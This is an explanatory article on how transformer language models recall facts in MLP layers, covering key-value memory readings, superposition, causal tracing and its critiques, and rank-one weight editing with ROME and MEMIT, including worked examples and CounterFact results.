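# Factual recall in transformer MLP layers: locating, editing and trying to decompose the lookup

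## MLP layers and what it would mean to read a fact lookup

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, or piece of text. In factual recall, the right continuation depends on information the text does not contain. After "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a capable model puts most of its probability on "basketball". The prompt names no sport, so the information must come from the model's weights, the numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. Researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, here (Michael Jordan, plays the sport of, basketball). The lookup is the computation that turns the tokens of the subject's name into the subject's stored attributes.

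Most current language models are transformers, which alternate attention layers with feed-forward layers, also called multilayer perceptrons or MLPs. Much of the evidence since 2020 places the lookup in the MLP layers. They have room for it, since they hold two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, according to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They have also been harder to understand than attention layers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) supplied much of the vocabulary for taking transformers apart, but they worked mainly on small models with no MLP layers, which they called a major weakness of the work.

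### From the prompt to an answer

The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; "Michael" and "Jordan" are one token each. An embedding table gives each token a vector, which is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Each attention and MLP layer takes a linear projection of the stream as input and adds a vector back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's embedding and everything the layers so far have added. Whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer adds its negative.

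Attention layers move information between positions, while MLP layers act on each position separately. In models of this kind, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the two halves of the name can first be combined at "Jordan". Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, traces the route for a very similar prompt. An attention layer copies "Michael" into the stream at "Jordan". MLP layers at that position detect the combination and add attributes to the stream, such as playing basketball or having been a Chicago Bull. A later attention layer then copies the sport to the last position, which in the prompt above is "of".

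The model multiplies the final stream vector by an unembedding matrix to get one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j). Beckmann presents the route as an idealisation and notes that attention layers can also store associations in their own weights.

### Neurons as keys and values

Leaving out constant terms, an MLP layer computes

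MLP(x) = W_out f(W_in x)

where x is the stream vector at one position. W_in maps it to a longer vector, typically four times as long, with one entry per neuron. The function f acts on each entry separately; a common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. W_out maps the result back to the length of the stream. Write k_i for the row of W_in that belongs to neuron i and v_i for the matching column of W_out, and the same formula becomes a sum over neurons:

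MLP(x) = Σ_i f(k_i · x) v_i

Geva and colleagues interpret this sum as a memory. The input weights k_i are a key, a pattern to compare with the stream, and the output weights v_i are a value, a vector to add to the stream. The better the stream matches the key, the more of the value the layer adds. Unlike an ordinary dictionary, which returns one entry per query, an MLP layer compares the input with all its keys at once and adds up the values of those that match.

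Two neurons are enough to illustrate the lookup. Suppose the stream has six coordinates, which represent the first name Michael, the last name Jordan, the first name Babe, the last name Ruth, playing basketball and playing baseball. After attention, the stream at "Jordan" is (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Neuron 1 has the key (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and the value (0, 0, 0, 0, 3, 0). Neuron 2 has the key (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0) and the value (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 3). Let f subtract 1 and then apply ReLU. The dot products of the stream with the two keys are 2 and 0, which f maps to 1 and 0. The layer therefore adds 3 to the basketball coordinate and leaves the others unchanged. If the last two coordinates are the logits for the two sports, and we ignore all other tokens, basketball has a probability of about 95%.

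For "Michael Smith", the dot product with the first key is only 1, which f reduces to 0, so the layer adds nothing. The layer needs f's threshold because a purely linear layer would add half as much of the basketball vector for every Michael as it does for Michael Jordan.

The example also contains two different operations, which Beckmann calls feature combination and feature recall. W_in combines features of the input into a new one (Michael and Jordan together), and W_out retrieves what training has attached to that combination. Beckmann concedes that the mathematics does not separate the two operations, since any matrix product can be computed column by column as a set of detectors or row by row as a set of stored vectors.

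Geva and colleagues tested whether trained keys match patterns a person would recognise. They took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, sampled 160 of its 65,536 neurons, and retrieved the 25 sentence beginnings that activated each one most. Graduate students in language processing found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron, 3.6 on average, and the patterns covered 65 to 80% of the retrieved examples. In layers 1 to 9 the patterns were mostly shallow. For example, one neuron in layer 1 responded to text ending in the word "substitutes". In higher layers the patterns were more often topics, such as television shows.

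The results for the values were less clear. The same group multiplied each value by the model's output embeddings to see which token it promotes most, then checked whether that token came next in the text that most activated the corresponding key. It almost never did in layers 1 to 10. In higher layers the agreement rose to 3.5%, which is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance but still a small minority of neurons.

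Another reason not to picture the layer as a tidy list of entries is that many of its neurons are active at once. A typical input activated between 10 and 50% of them, and in at least about 68% of cases the top token for the layer's whole output was not the top token for any single value in it. This much activity also means that the annotators could have seen only a small part of what each neuron responds to. The training text runs to more than 100 million tokens, so a neuron with an average rate of activity is active on roughly ten million or more, while the annotators' patterns describe only the top 25.

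That model is small and old. Newer ones mostly use a gated layer, W_out [(W_gate x) ⊙ Swish(W_in x)], where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU. Each neuron then has two input patterns, whose responses are multiplied, but still one output vector, so the key-value reading carries over. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) tests this reading on models including Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. It uses sparse autoencoders for comparison, which are auxiliary networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features at a time.

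In a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, simple classifiers detected properties of the text with an accuracy of 0.827 using plain neuron activations and 0.846 using autoencoder features. But the same test on a transformer with random weights gave 0.798, so accuracy on this test is only weak evidence of what the layer learned in training. A result from Ye and colleagues is more relevant to fact lookup. When they kept only the ten most active neurons at each token, those neurons accounted for 16% of the variance in the layer's output in Gemma-2-2B and 24% in Llama-3.1-8B. The output therefore depends on many neurons at once, even though many of them may be interpretable individually.

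### Superposition

The crowd may arise partly because models represent more features than they have neurons or dimensions. In this arrangement, called superposition, each feature gets a direction spread over many neurons, and the directions are only nearly at right angles to one another. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) produced it in very small networks. Each network compressed a list of features x into a shorter vector h = Wx and recovered x as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), with W and b trained to make the recovery accurate. With five features and two dimensions, the network kept only the two most important features when most features were active at once. When each feature was rarely active, it represented more than two.

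The geometry shows why rarity matters. Suppose five sports are unit vectors spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle, in the order basketball, baseball, football, tennis, golf, and each sport's score is its dot product with the stored vector. If only basketball is stored, it scores 1, its neighbours baseball and golf score 0.31, and the other two score −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 and applying ReLU leaves only basketball, at 0.69. If the stored vector is instead the sum of basketball and football, each of them scores 0.19 and the same step reduces both to zero, but baseball scores 0.62 and stays positive even though it was not stored.

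Facts suit this kind of compression well because there are very many of them, each is needed only rarely, and two facts of the same type seldom have to be represented at the same token. The stream at "Jordan" must carry Michael Jordan's sport but not Babe Ruth's, which is needed at "Ruth". Interference between the sports of different athletes therefore does little harm. This is an argument about what training would favour, and the 2022 demonstrations come from toy networks. Elhage, Hume and colleagues thought it very unclear how far those demonstrations carry over to real networks.

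If real models store facts this way, the two-neuron example is too simple. "Plays basketball" would be a direction rather than a single coordinate, and each neuron would help look up many unrelated names. Beckmann points out that the weights would still encode associations between directions. But f acts on each neuron separately, so following a direction through the layer requires tracking every neuron it affects.

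### Where, where to edit, and how

The claim that a model "stores" a fact in some layer can be an answer to three different questions. The first is where recall happens, meaning which internal activations the answer depends on. Researchers study this by intervening on activations. Causal tracing, for example, corrupts the subject in the prompt, restores chosen activations and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. The second question is where someone could edit the weights to change the model's answer, and researchers test this by making the edit. The third is how the weights compute the answer.

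These differ even in the small model above. Suppose someone wants it to answer "baseball" for Michael Jordan. Rewriting the value of neuron 1 would do it. So would adding a neuron in a later layer with the same key and threshold and the value (0, 0, 0, 0, −3, 3), which cancels basketball and adds baseball. The second edit leaves the old association untouched in the earlier layer, so a successful edit is weak evidence about where the fact was. A successful restoration of activations doesn't identify the layer either, because the stream carries everything forward. Putting back the vector at "Jordan" recovers the answer equally well just after the MLP layer and several layers later, up to the point where attention copies the sport to another position.

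Researchers can locate where a model looks up a fact without learning how the lookup works. In 2023, the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind studied how Pythia 2.8B, an open model, recalled the sports of 1,500 athletes. By disabling parts of the network, the team narrowed the lookup to five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons in total, but it could not explain how those layers performed the lookup.

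### What counts as a readable step

An explanation of that kind would break the computation into readable steps, which are intermediate results that each have a meaning beyond a list of the inputs that produce them. A computation is decomposable if such steps together account for its output. Elhage, Hume and colleagues regard decomposability as a precondition for reverse engineering, because it lets a person reason about a network without holding all of it in mind.

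Addition has readable steps. To add 47 and 38, one adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 4, 3 and 1 to get 8, which gives 85. The carry means that the units digits add up to ten or more, a rule that covers 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits without listing them. A researcher who found a neuron that was active exactly when there was a carry could predict its behaviour on sums the network had never processed. A table of all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 would give the same answers without intermediate steps, and a reader could look up 47 + 38 in it without learning anything about 46 + 38.

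Correct answers on a fixed set of examples do not show whether a network has memorised a list or learned a rule, and the same network can go from one to the other. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss grokking, in which a network seems for a long time only to memorise its training examples and then abruptly starts getting new ones right. The network's internal complexity typically falls as this happens, as one would expect if a short rule had replaced a long list.

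The sports of athletes look much more like the table. Knowing that Tim Duncan played basketball doesn't help one work out that George Brett played baseball. Google DeepMind gives the example of a hypothetical neuron that outputs 3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge and so on through the names. One can always write its output as 3 × is_LeBron_James + 1 × is_Aaron_Judge + ..., which is exact over a finite list of names but only restates the list. A neuron that responded only to Michael Jordan, like neuron 1 above, would be far easier to read, though it would only show which row of the table the input had matched. Storing facts this way would also be inefficient, because it would take one neuron for every person, place and thing the model can recognise.

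## How causal tracing locates factual recall in mid-layer MLPs

To work out how a network computes an athlete's sport, researchers first need to know which layers to study. Much of the evidence pointing to MLP layers comes from causal tracing, a method that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Causal tracing compares three runs of the same prompt.

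### Three runs of the same prompt

In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researcher saves the stream vector at every token after every layer, along with the output of each attention and MLP layer. In the corrupted run, the researcher uses the same prompt but adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. For "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the noise changes only the starting vectors at "Michael" and "Jordan". Without a usable name, the model assigns a lower probability to "basketball".

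The third run starts from the same noisy embeddings, but at one token and one layer the researcher replaces the activation with the value saved from the clean run. The model then computes everything after that point as usual.

Write P(o) for the probability of the correct object o in the clean run, P\*(o) for its probability in the corrupted run, and P\*(o | h) for its probability in the corrupted run with the clean activation h restored. The total effect of the corruption and the indirect effect of h are

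TE = P(o) − P\*(o)

IE(h) = P\*(o | h) − P\*(o)

Suppose "basketball" has a probability of 0.80 in the clean run and 0.10 in the corrupted run, for a total effect of 0.70. If restoring the stream vector at "Jordan" after some middle layer raises the probability to 0.45, the indirect effect is 0.35. If restoring the vector at "plays" after the same layer raises it only to 0.12, the indirect effect is 0.02. In this prompt, the vector at "Jordan" carries much of the information that the noise removed, and the vector at "plays" carries almost none of it.

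Indirect effects do not add up to the total effect, because the residual stream passes the same information from one layer to the next. If the vector at "Jordan" one layer later also has an indirect effect of 0.35, the two vectors together do not account for the whole 0.70.

Researchers average both quantities over many facts. If a second fact has a clean probability of 0.30, a corrupted one of 0.10 and a restored one of 0.25, its total effect is 0.20 and its indirect effect is 0.15, so the averages over the two facts are 0.45 and 0.25. Confident predictions have more influence on these averages because they have more probability to lose. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, avoid this by dividing each fact's indirect effect by its total effect before averaging. With these invented numbers, their method gives 50% and 75%, or 62.5% on average, while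 dividing the average indirect effect by the average total effect gives 56%.

### What the traces of GPT-2 XL showed

Meng and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, OpenAI's 2019 model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They collected 1,000 prompts that the model completed with the correct object. For each prompt they drew the noise ten times, with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings. The noise lowered the average probability of the correct token from 27.0% to about 8.5%, a drop they report as an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Noise with the same standard deviation as the embeddings did too little damage for them to measure what repairs it.

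Two places in the network had large indirect effects. One was the last token of the prompt in the last layers, which is unsurprising because the prediction comes from there. The other, which was the new finding, was the last token of the subject in the middle layers. Restoring a single stream vector there, after layer 15, recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the total effect. In a prompt that begins with the subject, the vector at "Jordan" cannot depend on the words "plays the sport of", which come later. If the sport is already in that vector, the model must have retrieved it before the prompt specified which attribute was needed.

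The residual stream vector contains the output of every earlier layer, so restoring it does not show whether MLP or attention layers matter more. When the group restored only MLP outputs at the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 points for attention outputs. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more than the MLPs, as one would expect if attention copies the answer there.

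A further test involved severing the MLP layers. The small model, in which one MLP layer adds 3 to a basketball coordinate whenever the stream contains both "Michael" and "Jordan", illustrates this. Suppose noise removes the names, so the layer adds nothing. Restoring the clean stream just before the layer brings the names back, and the layer adds its 3. If the researcher also severs the layer by freezing its output at the corrupted value of zero, the same restoration brings back the names but not the sport. Restoring the stream just after the layer brings back the sport whether or not the layer is severed. If severing removes the effect of restoring the stream at some point, that point therefore comes before the lookup; otherwise it comes after.

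In GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues froze the MLP outputs at one token position to their values from the corrupted run, then restored clean residual stream vectors at that position. Restoring vectors in the lowest layers lost its effect, while restoring those in higher layers kept most of its effect. Freezing the attention outputs instead produced no such transition. This result is better evidence for the role of the MLP layers than the 6.6 points alone, because it suggests that a clean representation of the name is of little use until MLP layers have processed it. However, the frozen outputs come from a noisy run, so they may add misleading information as well as remove the correct information.

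Based on these results, the group proposed that each middle MLP layer takes a representation of the subject as input and adds stored properties of that subject to the residual stream. In this account, the additions accumulate over several layers, and attention later copies the result to the last token. The group also conjectured that any one of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well.

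The same pattern appeared in GPT-2 Medium and Large and in two models from the research group EleutherAI, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion). In both EleutherAI models, attention in the first layers at the last subject token mattered more than in GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues suggested that this early attention might store some of the associations, or that the parts of a name have to be combined more quickly in models with fewer layers (28 and 44).

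### One layer or ten

The 6.6-point effect for MLP layers comes from restoring ten consecutive layers at a time, from four below the plotted layer to five above it. Meng and colleagues used blocks because restoring a single MLP output had a negligible effect in most cases. The peak plotted at layer 17 is therefore the joint effect of ten layers, about a fifth of the network.

Averaging also hides differences between facts. The best MLP window at one fixed place raised the average probability of the correct token to 15.0%. Choosing the best window separately for each prompt raised the average to 23.6%, close to the 27.0% of the clean run. Picking the largest of many noisy measurements inflates the result somewhat, but the gap is also consistent with the effect peaking in different places for different facts.

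Activation patching means replacing activations from one run with those from another. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) examined how much restoring layers in windows contributes to the peak. They restored the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL one at a time, summed the effects of neighbouring layers, and compared the sums with the effect of restoring the same number of layers together. Restoring single layers produced a fairly weak peak near layer 15. For windows of three, five and ten layers, the peak from restoring the layers together was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the peak of the sums.

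Zhang and Nanda offer two possible reasons why restoring a window of layers has a larger effect than the sum of restoring each layer alone. The layers may jointly perform a step that none of them can perform alone, or restoring several at once may keep corrupted information from flowing between them. A third reason is that probability does not rise linearly with the logit. Suppose the answer has a probability of 1% in the corrupted run and each of two layers adds 2 to its logit. Either layer alone raises the probability to 6.9%, a gain of 5.9 points. Both together add 4 to the logit and raise the probability to 35.5%, a gain of 34.5 points, even though the layers do not interact. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the window's effect typically exceeded the sum by at least 20% across the metrics Zhang and Nanda tried, including one that uses logits directly.

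### Noise or another subject

The corruption method affects the results even more than the window size does. Instead of adding noise, a researcher can replace the subject with another of the same kind, for example by running the model on "The Colosseum is in" and restoring activations from "The Eiffel Tower is in". Zhang and Nanda built 145 such pairs from the 2022 data and repeated the MLP traces on GPT-2 XL with windows of five layers. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 that was barely noticeable with swapped subjects. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects.

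Swapping one subject for another keeps the information they share, such as being a famous building in a European capital, so restoring an activation can only bring back what distinguishes Paris from Rome. Adding noise removes much of the shared information too. This difference alone could lead the two procedures to give different results, without either being wrong.

Zhang and Nanda worry more that noise may stop the model's components from working in their usual way, because the model never receives embeddings with large random noise during training. Their evidence comes from a different task and a smaller model, GPT-2 small, which has to complete a sentence about John and Mary in which John gives Mary something. In clean runs, certain attention heads that copy names directed 58% of their attention to the correct name. When noise corrupted the second "John", they split their attention almost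 evenly between the two names, at 26% and 21%. When the names were swapped instead, the heads worked normally, with the roles of the names exchanged. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and do not claim that the peaks for factual recall are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, swapping gave sharper peaks than adding noise.

The choice of measure also changes how the effect is distributed across tokens. Zhang and Nanda compared the probability of the correct answer with the logit difference. The logit difference is the correct answer's logit minus the alternative answer's, for instance Paris minus Rome, so anything that raises the logits of all cities equally cancels out. They summed the MLP effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided by the same sum for the middle subject tokens.

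| Corruption | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise as the corruption and the logit difference as the metric, the middle tokens of the subject's name have a larger summed effect than the last one. The special role of the last subject token in GPT-2 XL therefore partly results from measuring probabilities. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping subjects and measuring logit differences where possible. Some recent work has adopted logit differences. For example, *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) scores a prompt about the location of a Virginia state road by the logit of "Virginia" minus that of "Milan".

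Meng and colleagues had tested variations that also corrupted the token after the subject or drew the noise to match the mean and covariance of real embeddings, and the traces kept their shape. These variations still add random noise, however, so they do not address the difference that swapping reveals.

### Different wordings and different routes to an answer

If causal tracing located a fact, rewording the prompt should not move the trace's peak. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026, *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*) tested this on GPT-2 XL with their software for inspecting and editing models. The trace for "Paris" peaked at layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 with a prompt about finding the tower in a city, and at layer 20 with one about the most iconic structure. Rewording also moved the peak for the Space Needle's location in Seattle from layer 18 to layer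 14.

These are only a handful of examples, and Benz and colleagues say more systematic work is needed to confirm them. The layers also stay in one region of the network, and their eight-layer spread is narrower than the ten-layer windows used in 2022. The examples fit the claim that recall depends on the middle layers, but they are evidence against treating the peak as the location of a particular fact.

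One reason a peak might move is that a model can reach the same answer in several ways. When Benz and colleagues applied the unembedding matrix to the residual stream, "Seattle" was already among the ten highest-scoring tokens by layer 3 in two of the Space Needle prompts. They attribute this to an association between "downtown" and "Seattle", because "Seattle" no longer appeared early when "downtown" was elsewhere in the sentence. The trace still peaked at layer 14.

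Some of the original causal traces may show the model guessing from a word in the subject's name rather than recalling a stored fact. For the manufacturer of Windows Media Player, Meng and colleagues found the decisive activations at "Windows" rather than at "Player". For the place where Madame de Montesson died, they found them at "Madame". A model could guess a French city from that title without having stored anything about the woman.

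A model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has stored her birthplace or because her name looks Swedish. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) sorts prompts into exact recall, heuristics, guesswork and ordinary language modelling, and traces each group separately. Exact recall depended on the middle MLP layers, as in the 2022 study. For heuristics and guesswork, late MLP layers at the last token of the prompt were critical. This supports the 2022 result for facts that a model has stored. It also means that an average over all correctly completed prompts, such as the 1,000 from 2022, may mix several mechanisms.

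Some knowledge seems to have no stable location. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) applied causal tracing to prompts that ask for the current year or date, and found no layer or token position that was important across all four types of prompt.

### Other model families

Since the early traces came from GPT-style models, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models from four families in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*: GPT, Meta's LLaMA, Alibaba's Qwen, and DeepSeek's further-trained versions of Qwen and LLaMA models. They added noise and then restored activations, using 100 facts that the models completed correctly. In the GPT and LLaMA models, restoring early MLP layers at the last subject token had the largest effects. In the Qwen models and the DeepSeek models built on them, restoring early attention layers also had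 large effects, which stood out most in the 1.5-billion-parameter versions.

Choe and colleagues got a different result by severing layers. They first used the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, to find where the effects were most concentrated. The coefficient is 0 when all layers contribute equally and approaches 1 when a single layer contributes everything. They then severed the layers with the highest concentration and measured how far the indirect effect fell.

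| Model | Fall after severing MLP | Fall after severing attention |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 70% | 31% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89% | 11% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 84% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 84% | 0% |

On this measure, Qwen depends on its MLP layers about as heavily as LLaMA does. Choe and colleagues argue that severing underestimates attention, because information can take other paths around a blocked attention layer. They therefore ran a third test, setting the attention or MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero in five consecutive layers. They then measured what share of the model's 50 most probable tokens were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. This share dropped substantially in Qwen when they zeroed early attention layers, but in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B it did so when they zeroed early MLP layers.

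The third test measures whether the model produces words related to the subject, which is a looser criterion than giving the right object. Blocking early attention can also stop the model from combining the parts of a name, which would lower the score even if attention stored no facts. Choe and colleagues partly addressed this problem by tracing 100 prompts with single-token subjects, and restoring attention still had a strong effect in Qwen. But the results did not divide cleanly by model family. LLaMA-3.2-3B responded more like Qwen when they blocked attention, and one of the DeepSeek models gave inconsistent results. None of the design features they compared, such as MLP width, number of attention heads or vocabulary size, explained the differences.

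Park and Jo reached a more moderate conclusion about Qwen. They traced the instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, along with two diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. In all four, the main early site was the MLP layers at the last subject token. Disabling MLP layers pointed to the same site. In Qwen and the diffusion model initialised from its weights, early attention also had an effect, though a smaller one than the MLP layers. Together with the severing results from Choe and colleagues, these findings make it more likely that early attention in Qwen contributes alongside the MLP layers than that it replaces them.

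### Several layers, and more than one set of them

A peak in a trace can also suggest that the layers around it form one continuous block. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) searched LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B for the smallest set of layers that has to process a subject before the model can answer. They used swapped subjects rather than noise.

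For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they first look for the earliest layer after which the vectors at her name need no more processing. They test a layer by copying its vectors at her name into all higher layers and checking whether the model still answers "German". They then start from the embeddings and skip as many layers as possible. The skipped layers receive activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates, so these layers can contribute only information that favours "English". In their illustration, the embedding of Merkel's name can go straight into layer 4 but not into layer 5, and the output of layer 4 can go straight into layer 8.

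For most attributes tested, the path ended in the early or middle layers, which agrees with the traces. It included multiple layers and often skipped some in between. Most facts also had at least one alternative path, usually longer and deeper, that produced the same answer. These alternatives show what the model can do when researchers reroute its computation, but the model may not use them in an ordinary run. Still, because they exist, a low indirect effect at a layer is weak evidence that the layer could not supply the fact. Each layer in this search includes both attention and MLP, so the paths do not separate the two.

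### From activations to weights

An indirect effect applies only to one activation, on one prompt, after one corruption. An average over many prompts supports the broader claim that recall usually passes through the MLP outputs of the middle layers. Neither shows which weights store the fact, because a layer's output depends on both its own weights and what earlier layers added to its input, and restoring the output restores their combined effect.

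Suppose layer 10 detects Michael Jordan and adds 1 to the basketball coordinate, and layer 20 adds three times the coordinate's current value, whoever the athlete is. If basketball and baseball are the only possible answers and baseball's logit is zero, basketball has a probability of 98% in the clean run. When the name is corrupted, neither layer adds anything and the probability falls to 50%. Restoring only layer 20's output raises it to 95%, recovering 45 of the 48 percentage points lost, even though layer 20 has no weights specific to Michael Jordan. To test whether middle MLP layers store facts, Meng and colleagues had to change the weights, which they did with a method called ROME.

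## How ROME and MEMIT write a new fact into MLP weights

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes a single weight matrix so that the model gives a new object for one subject and relation. If the middle MLP layers store a subject's properties, as Meng and colleagues proposed, rewriting the weights of one such layer should be enough to replace a property. The change should also hold when the question is reworded and not affect other subjects. The group did not intend ROME as a practical way to update models. Their follow-up, MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer), is closer to practical because it writes thousands of facts at once.

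### A weight matrix as a memory

ROME edits W_out, the second matrix of the MLP layer, and leaves W_in unchanged. Geva and colleagues gave each neuron its own key and value, whereas ROME uses one key and one value for the whole layer at each token. The key is the vector of neuron activations, k = f(W_in x), and the value is the vector the layer adds to the residual stream, v = W_out k. In the formulas below, W stands for W_out.

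One matrix can hold many key-value pairs. Kowshik and Feucht (2024), in *Factual Association*, start with the simplest case, where the keys have length one and are at right angles to each other. The matrix W = Σ_i v_i k_iᵀ then returns every value exactly, because k_iᵀk_j is 1 when i and j are the same and 0 otherwise. If the keys overlap, the matrix can hold more pairs than it has dimensions, but it returns the values with errors. The best such matrix minimises the total squared error ‖WK − V‖², where the columns of K and V are the keys and values. Bau and colleagues used this idea to edit image-generating networks, for example to put hats on horses, before anyone applied it to language models.

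At the minimum, W satisfies WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Meng and colleagues assume that training has left the layer in this state for some unknown set of keys and values. They write C for KKᵀ and look for a new matrix W′ that keeps the squared error as small as possible while mapping one new key k\* exactly to one new value v\*. Adding the constraint W′k\* = v\* with a vector Λ of Lagrange multipliers changes the condition for the minimum to

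W′C = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ

Subtracting WC = VKᵀ removes the unknown values and leaves (W′ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ, or W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ. The constraint then determines Λ, and the edit is

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The first factor, v\* − Wk\*, is the residual, the difference between the output the editor wants and the layer's current output. The row vector after it determines how much of the residual the edit adds to the layer's output for each key. Even if the assumption about training doesn't hold, the same formula minimises the total squared change in the layer's outputs for the old keys.

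### Where the key, the value and C come from

Meng and colleagues compute k\* by running the model on the subject's name after various short random texts and averaging the activation vectors at the last subject token. The averaging is meant to make the edit work wherever the name appears.

The value is harder to find because the vector for "plays baseball" can't be written down directly, so ROME searches for it by gradient descent. It replaces the layer's output at the last subject token with a trial vector z and adjusts z until the model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "baseball". A second term in the objective penalises changes in what the model predicts after "Michael Jordan is a", so that the model still treats him as the same kind of thing. The weights stay fixed during this search, which takes at most 20 steps. The formula then writes the key-value pair into the matrix.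 The whole edit takes about two seconds on GPT-2 XL.

Because the search runs through all the later layers, v\* is whatever vector makes those layers produce "baseball". It may not resemble anything the model adds to the residual stream for actual baseball players. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can hold the association, but it doesn't reveal an interpretable step in the lookup.

C is the uncentred covariance of the keys, the average of kkᵀ without subtracting the mean. Multiplying C by a constant does not change the ROME edit, because the constant cancels. Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 activation vectors for all kinds of tokens in Wikipedia articles, not just names. In GPT-2 XL they edited layer 18, at the centre of the MLP effect in their causal traces. Whether tracing is a good guide to which layer to edit is a separate question.

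### An edit worked by hand

In a small example, a layer has two neurons and two outputs, and W is the identity matrix, so every key returns itself. The old keys are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), which gives C = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. The edit should make k\* = (1, 0) return v\* = (3, 1).

The residual is (3, 1) − (1, 0) = (2, 1). C⁻¹k\* is (2/3, −1/3), and its dot product with k\* is 2/3, so the row vector in the edit is (1, −1/2). Multiplying the residual by this row and adding the identity gives

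W′ = [[3, −1], [1, 0.5]]

The key (1, 0) now returns (3, 1), as required. The key (1, 1) lies in the direction that the old keys share most. Its output has moved from (1, 1) to (2, 1.5), which is half the residual. With the identity matrix in place of C, the row would have been (1, 0), and the output for (1, 1) would have moved by the whole residual.

This protection disturbs (0, 1), which would not have moved without C but now moves by half the residual in the opposite direction. The total squared disturbance over the two keys is still half of what it would have been without C. In a real layer, C⁻¹ likewise turns the edit away from directions that are common in keys from ordinary text and towards directions in which a change affects fewer keys.

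### How well single edits worked

Earlier tests often asked editors to insert objects that the model already considered likely. Meng and colleagues therefore built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements that usually start with a lower probability than the true ones. One record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. Three scores measure the result:

- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new object has a higher probability than the old one on the prompt used for editing.
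- The paraphrase score applies the same criterion to rewordings, such as "Gazi University is headquartered in".
- The neighbourhood score uses other subjects that share the old object, such as Turkish institutions in Ankara, and counts how often the old object still has the higher probability.

For single edits the results, in per cent, were as follows.

| Model and method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
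|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model the new object but spread it to the neighbours. Limiting the weight changes protected the neighbours, but the edit failed on about half the paraphrases. ROME avoided both problems. The random prefixes helped, since removing them lowered the harmonic mean of the three scores on GPT-2 XL from 89.2 to 86.1.

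The scores only compare the new object with the old one, so an edit could pass even if the model's answer was a third object. This hardly matters on the editing prompt, where ROME made the new object 97.9 percentage points more probable than the old one on average. On paraphrases the difference was 62.7 points, so the edit was weaker there despite its score of 96.4.

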